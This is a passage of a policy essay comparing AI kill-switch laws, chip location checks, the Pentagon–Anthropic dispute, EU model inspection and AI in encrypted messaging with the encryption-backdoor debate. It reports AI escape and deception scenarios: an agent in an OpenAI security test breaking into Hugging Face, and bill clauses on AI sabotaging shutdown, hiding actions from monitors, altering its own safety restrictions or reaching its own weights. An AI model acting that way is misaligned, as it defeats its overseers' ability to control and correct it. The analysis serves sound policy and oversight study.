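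The original bill also gave Nvidia more reason for its fear than the company's opponents admit. The May 2025 text ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and obliged the secretary to require any additional mechanisms the study showed to be appropriate. A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* removed that passage and added the kill-switch clause. Under the draft, the secretary also did not have to require mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The 2026 version narrowed this exemption to mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" it.

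Foster intends to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would be close to a kill switch, since whoever issues the licences could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

### Designing a check that cannot do much harm

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, or in the low-level software that runs it, that helps enforce a rule about the chip's use. Designers try to answer the security objection by limiting what the mechanism can do, so that an attacker who takes control of it gains little. The location check that the CAIS Action Fund describes is visible to the chip's owner and runs separately from the owner's computations. It builds on remote attestation, an existing feature that lets a chip prove to a distant computer what software it is running.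 An intruder who took over the check's timing server could falsify results or learn roughly where chips are, but could not read their data or turn them off.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed operating licences as an alternative to secret monitoring and insecure backdoors. The chip itself checks whether it has a valid licence, so nobody needs outside access to it. A thief who stole the key that signs licences could keep smuggled chips running but could not directly stop anyone else's. However, an attacker who blocked renewals could stop every chip whose licence ran out. Shorter licences give a government tighter control but leave honest owners less time to recover from such an attack or from a breakdown at the licensing office.

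Complexity, one of the 2015 paper's three general objections, applies only modestly to a location check. The check adds some code to systems that already report temperature and power use, and the bill orders a study of whether the mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. The danger of a concentrated target is real but small. The CAIS Action Fund says location data stays with companies unless they find a problem, but the bill also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. A foreign intelligence service would value that record because it would show where other countries' computing power is, although it would not reveal what anyone computed.

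Jurisdiction is the hardest of the three. The chips are in other countries, some of which restrict what data may leave, and the bill leaves it to the department to work out how its rules would apply there. China summoned Nvidia before any such rule existed, so even a harmless mechanism may reduce trust in American manufacturers abroad to some degree.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Lieu was also an original cosponsor of the *Chip Security Act*. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent in one of its security tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure brought the bill attention but probably did not shape its contents, because the draft on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of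 Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The requirement on accounts is broader than the bill's title suggests, because a company must be able to suspend any account that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as a risk, and the risk may be only that the user will break the law or the company's terms of service.

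Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
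- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the clause on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. AI agents often do things nobody intended, so the loss-of-control clause would leave the secretary wide discretion.

If the secretary determines that an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the secretary may order proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then verifies this by audit, on-site inspection or other means. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If five days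 pass without a decision, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that defies an order faces fines of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

No judge has to approve an order beforehand, so this safeguard is weaker than the court orders Comey wanted to rely on for access to messages. But users and Congress would learn of each order, whereas Britain issued its notice to Apple in secret.

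Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that the Hugging Face breach might fall outside the bill, because it began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue about the first point, since the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agent had left that environment. The revenue threshold looks like a bigger gap. An unreleased model has no sales, and on a literal reading a model in its first calendar year on the market has no sales from the previous year either. The department could fix this in the annual update of definitions that the bill requires.

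In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Models that run on a company's own computers

*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, calls the required switch a backdoor that attackers will eventually exploit. It concedes that the analogy has limits, because Clipper compromised confidentiality and this bill concerns availability, but argues that both create one security problem to solve another. The article also mistakes the flaw Blaze found in Clipper for a way in for outsiders, and wrongly says that the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch.

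The admission about availability weakens the comparison more than the author allows. Customers notice at once when a model is turned off, and the company can turn it back on, whereas nobody can make messages secret again after a thief has read them. The objection about forward secrecy therefore doesn't apply to shutdowns. An outage can still do lasting harm if a bank or a power grid depends on the model. The bill directs the department to consider that risk, along with measures such as switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

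The bill also orders the company to act, rather than giving the government a technical key. A company that hosts a model can normally stop it already, by shutting down servers or refusing requests. An intruder who controls those servers can do the same. Complexity is a much weaker objection here than it was to a rule for hundreds of thousands of software developers, because few companies would meet the thresholds and a complete stop needs little new code. Disabling one capability while leaving the rest working is harder, especially if a model runs in several companies' data centres.

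An AI system might resist being shut down, a problem "Keys Under Doormats" had no reason to address. A switch that works on ordinary software may fail against an AI agent that has tampered with the monitoring, and several of the bill's covered incidents involve such behaviour. This is a reason to test the switch regularly, but not a reason to leave it out.

The concentrated target mostly disappears, but two smaller dangers remain. A company might respond to the law by building one control that stops everything at once, which would attract intruders more than several separate controls would. An impostor might also send a false order, and the threat of a penalty of $20 million a day would discourage the company from taking time to check it. The second danger is manageable because one department dealing with a handful of companies can agree with them in advance on how to authenticate an order,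 which is far easier than recognising genuine requests from thousands of police forces.

Of the objections in "Keys Under Doormats," the one about jurisdiction applies best to mandated shutdown. An order from Washington could stop a model for customers all over the world, and the CyberScoop author expects foreign governments to avoid American AI agents for that reason. Foreign customers already depend on American law, because American companies must obey it, but the bill would make that dependence harder to ignore. Other governments could demand the same power. An AI company could meet such demands more easily than a messaging service can share keys with several governments, because it can suspend a model in one country and keep it running in another, while a conversation between two countries has only one session key.

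### Switches in chips and copies of the weights

Most of this reassurance depends on the weights staying on computers the company controls. Some developers publish their weights, thieves may steal others, and an AI system may gain access to its own, a possibility the bill mentions. An order to the company does not shut down those copies. A developer could build a shutdown routine into the software it distributes with the weights, but anyone who runs a copy can delete it, much as two Clipper users could agree to leave out the access field. The bill requires the department to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, but provides no way to stop these copies.

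To reach those copies, a government would have to put the switch in the chips, and nearly all of the 2015 paper's argument would then apply. Somebody would have to hold the key that authorises a stop command, keep it ready for an emergency and guard it for as long as the chips remained in use. A thief with that key could halt data centres in many countries at once, and so could an official who made a mistake. Every country that bought the chips would ask who could send the command, and some would want that power for themselves. Reber's warning about a single point of failure applies well to this design, as does the 2015 paper's comparison with remote control of airliners.

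Like Clipper, a chip switch would also be weak against users who want to escape it, because they have physical possession of the hardware. The 2026 version of the Chip Security Act requires an estimate of the cost of defeating chip security mechanisms on a large scale, and any proposal for a switch would need the same estimate. A stolen stop key would not expose data, and most owners could resume work once they had regained control, unless the designers had let the command disable a chip permanently.

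## Access to AI models and to users' conversations

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government stop a model. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use a model for purposes its maker had ruled out. European regulators want to examine models, and some governments want software that searches private messages for illegal content. Critics have called both the Pentagon's demand and the message searches backdoors, but only the searches expose the private communications that "Keys Under Doormats" set out to protect.

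### The Pentagon's demand

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic trains the commercial version to follow human values, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The Pentagon has a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software cannot block anything. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

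*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

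Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors had no basis in statute.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, which is very different from an open disagreement over contract terms. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court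 upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation still stood in mid-November.

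### A master key or a contract term

Galligan's *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* makes the fullest comparison with encryption. Galligan argues that if Anthropic makes a version of Claude that will do the forbidden things, even for the Pentagon alone, others can steal, copy or demand it. That version might be a specially retrained model, a setting that turns refusals off, or a deployment that skips the usual logs. Galligan likens it to a key that only the good guys are supposed to use. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, argue similarly from the Clipper chip that changing a safety feature for one powerful user creates vulnerabilities for everybody. Neither piece mentions "Keys Under Doormats", so any comparison with that paper's particular objections is an inference.

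The comparison is weak when it comes to theft. Someone who steals an escrow key can read other people's messages, whereas someone who steals an unrestricted Claude gets a powerful tool but no access to anybody else's Claude. The thief would also gain little more than by stealing the ordinary version, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to ignore its limits. Galligan concedes that people can get around a model's limits in ways that have no equivalent in encryption, and thinks this makes exceptions more dangerous. But it seems instead to show that the weights need guarding whatever limits the model has.

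The worry about other people's demands is better founded. If Anthropic dropped its limits for one government, it would find it harder to refuse a second, just as Apple would if it built a means of access for Britain. But Anthropic had already given the Pentagon a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, and by Galligan's reasoning that exception should have been dangerous too.

The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to delete the two clauses from its usage policy, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means and could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Deleting the clauses would therefore not have changed any software. Galligan answers that the software would change later, the first time Claude refused an order and an officer pointed to the new contract. This is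 plausible, especially since the appeals court counted Claude's refusals against the company. Even then, Anthropic would be openly supplying a different product to a customer that runs it on its own networks, and other customers' copies would not change.

It is unclear how often Claude has obstructed the military. Galligan cites Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said that the safeguards on classified networks had "never been triggered". This does not necessarily contradict the appeals court, because one known series of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version.

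In court, it was the Pentagon that raised the fear of a backdoor. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, or that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Judge Lin answered that many suppliers of defence software could slip something harmful into an update. That is true, and the same power over updates makes phone makers' signing keys so valuable. But it is a reason to test each new version rather than to single out one supplier. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already run such tests before they approve a model.

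Bruce Schneier signed the 2015 paper and has criticized encryption backdoors for decades, but he did not treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as another backdoor dispute. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, call it "a normal market give and take" and never mention encryption. They argue that the Pentagon buys products that kill people and can reasonably ask for AI that meets its needs. Anthropic can decline, and the Pentagon can go to a competitor or use one of the dozens of models with published weights that it has already deployed. They object only to the government's threats. If the public finds AI surveillance or autonomous weapons unacceptable, they argue, it should get Congress to restrict them instead of relying on one company's contract.

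Anthropic's lawyer made a similar argument at the appeal hearing in May, when he said that the Pentagon could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Supporters of the Pentagon reply that giving up a product is harder once the armed forces depend on it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a vendor which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, accepts that concern and doubts that engineers can build moral limits into a model, since a rule against discussing pathogens also obstructs people who fight epidemics. It still thinks Anthropic was right to refuse unrestricted use, because loose terms encourage soldiers and officials to defer to the machine.

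Sanders and Schneier better describe the demand as the Pentagon made it, because it involved no hidden entrance and no third party's data. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is different, because the government might have used the act to make Anthropic retrain the model against its will. That would have resembled the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple write a special operating system to get into a terrorist's iPhone, which Lee and colleagues also discuss. The FBI bought a tool from another company and dropped the case, so no court decided whether the government can compel a company to weaken its own product.

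### Inspectors and copies of the weights

A regulator needs access to a model to judge whether it is dangerous. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model (Article 91) and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). For an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API, which lets other programs send questions to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. These powers took effect in August 2026. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

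How deep the access should go is unsettled. The Act does not mention weights in this passage, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI, a British defence research institute, criticises this omission in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* but does not compare inspection with encryption. Applying the 2015 objections to inspection is an inference, and whether they apply depends on which of three arrangements a regulator chooses.

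| Arrangement | What the inspector can do | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send the model questions and read its answers | Use of the model until the developer cancels the account |
| Weights on the developer's premises | Examine and retrain the model on the developer's computers | Little that is not already there, though more people get close to it |
| A copy of the weights | Anything, on the inspector's own computers | The model itself, permanently |

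Query access gives attackers almost no new target. A stolen account could be harmful if the developer had turned off the model's refusals for the test, but the developer can monitor the account and close it. However, the inspector learns only how the model responds to the questions asked. The developer also sees those questions, which may matter to a regulator that suspects it of preparing for the test.

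Inspectors who work on the developer's premises can do much more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that access to a model's internals lets evaluators find weaknesses more efficiently, study the computations behind an answer, and retrain the model to bring out abilities that its safety training had hidden. RUSI adds that as models become more sophisticated, evaluators will need more access to help developers find security flaws. The weights never leave the building, so there is no second copy elsewhere to steal. The remaining danger is a corrupt or careless insider, as at Telecom Italia, and a company can reduce it by supervising visitors and blocking large transfers out of its network.

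Giving a regulator a copy of the model is the only form of access that really reproduces the problem of key escrow. The regulator would have to guard a model that foreign intelligence services badly want, probably with less money and experience than the developer has. Other governments would ask for copies too, and each copy would add another place from which the model could be stolen. Unlike an escrow key, a copy of the model does not unlock anybody's messages, but its theft would be just as irreversible.

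Even this arrangement avoids some of the 2015 paper's objections. The developer knows about an inspection, which can take weeks and concerns only a few companies. It therefore doesn't need the secrecy, speed and universal coverage that, according to the 1997 report, caused most of the trouble with escrow. It also requires no new feature in the product that ordinary customers use. A regulator can therefore reasonably insist on seeing the weights but has little reason to take them away.

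Jurisdiction is again harder, because one government's order can conflict with another's rules. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. The company suspended the models for every customer because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from the rest. Taken literally, such an order would also shut out European inspectors, and the EU could fine a developer for obeying it.

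RUSI contrasts the European powers, which rest on a published statute, with an American executive order of the same month that provides for the US government to preview powerful models before anyone else. The American arrangement is voluntary, but a classified threshold determines which models it covers, and the government has not explained publicly what the access involves. The 2015 paper's standard was a proposal that outsiders can examine. The American scheme falls further short of that standard than the European one, which is incomplete because nobody has defined the depth of access.

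### Scanning messages on the phone

End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between two devices, but each device must hold a readable version. Client-side scanning software inspects content on the device, before encryption or after decryption, and reports anything forbidden. Some officials saw it as a way to resolve the dispute because it leaves the encryption intact and requires no escrow key.

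Apple announced such a system in August 2021. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would compute its "perceptual hash", a short fingerprint that stays the same if someone resizes the picture. The phone would then compare this with the fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. After about 30 matches, Apple could look at the pictures and report the user. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to detect such material. EU governments agreed in November 2025 on a version that left scanning voluntary.

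*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) argues against client-side scanning, which it treats as the next form of the demand for access that "Keys Under Doormats" opposed. Eleven of its fourteen authors had also signed the earlier paper. Unlike a wiretap order, which targets a suspect, a scanner searches everyone's device without suspicion. It also gives criminals a copy of the detector, so they can test altered images until one gets through, or make innocent-looking pictures that trigger a false report and send them to a victim. Nothing in the software limits it to child abuse images. Whoever controls the list of fingerprints could add a political cartoon, and users could not check because the list has to stay secret.

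This last objection is another form of the concentrated-target problem. The target is now the power to change the list, because a government or an intruder who gained it could search millions of phones at once. Apple proposed to use only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. That would have made it harder for one government to add fingerprints secretly, but it would not have prevented a law requiring Apple to use a different list. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

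Levy and Robinson, the GCHQ directors who had proposed the silent participant, replied in a 2022 paper that they saw no reason why scanning could not be safe in many situations. They argued that critics should judge each design against a particular kind of harm instead of rejecting the whole technique. Their argument is reasonable for known images, where a match is fairly strong evidence, but less convincing for AI classifiers, which estimate whether an unfamiliar picture or conversation is criminal. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless messages on a service that carries 50 million messages a day, it would produce about 50,000 false reports daily, each exposing a private message to a stranger.

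### AI assistants in encrypted apps

The company that runs an ordinary chatbot can read users' conversations and hand them over under a court order, so a government needs no special access. An assistant inside an encrypted app is different because, to summarise a group chat or suggest a reply, it reads messages that the other people in the chat thought only the group could see.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025; first released in late 2024) examines when the use of AI is compatible with end-to-end encryption. It starts from a strict definition, under which an outsider must learn nothing about a message, not even whether it contains a given word. A scanner that reports a match plainly fails this test. The paper bases its argument on that definition rather than on "Keys Under Doormats", so the connection between the two papers is an inference,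 though a close one.

The 2024 paper "How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" rejects using private messages to train a shared model. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data almost word for word, and attackers have found ways to extract these passages. For answering requests, the paper recommends a model that runs entirely on the user's phone as the safest choice. If the phone is not powerful enough, no third party should be able to see the messages that the app sends elsewhere, and the service should use them only to answer that user. The paper also recommends that an assistant generally be off until the user turns it on, and that companies not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses messages by default.

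Three products showed how far practice varied in early 2025:

- **Apple Intelligence** handles simple requests with a small model on the device and sends harder ones to Apple's own servers. It can also pass some to OpenAI's ChatGPT, but only if the user has enabled this, and by default it asks each time.
- **Samsung's Galaxy AI** does some tasks on the phone and others in the cloud. Samsung had not explained what security the cloud part used.
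- **Meta AI in WhatsApp** always runs in the cloud. In a group chat it reads only messages that mention it and replies to those messages. Meta may train on them, and users cannot opt out.

Apple's servers run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from seeing what happens inside. Knodel and colleagues consider this real protection, but different from encryption because it depends on hardware that researchers have repeatedly broken into. Computing directly on encrypted messages would avoid the problem, but one company estimated that this would cost about $5,000 for each word an average-sized model produced.

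Since then the industry has moved further towards sealed hardware. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which uses such hardware to let WhatsApp summarise unread messages without Meta being able to read them. The summaries are optional and off by default, as Knodel and colleagues had recommended. That October, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD versions of this hardware, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, so an ordinary hacker could not do it remotely, but a corrupt data centre employee or a government that could enter the building might.

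How much an intruder could learn depends largely on what the service keeps. Apple says its servers delete a user's data as soon as they have answered the request. Someone who broke in would therefore see only the requests that arrived between the break-in and its discovery, much like an intruder in a messaging service with forward secrecy. A company that stored the messages, or trained a shared model on them, would recreate the long-lived collection that made escrow dangerous.

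The main difference from exceptional access is that no government ordered companies to build these assistants. But when an assistant sends readable messages to a server, the police can ask for them. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages can say so in response to a court order, much as American telephone carriers can under the 1994 wiretap law. Once its assistant keeps readable copies, the company can no longer give that response.
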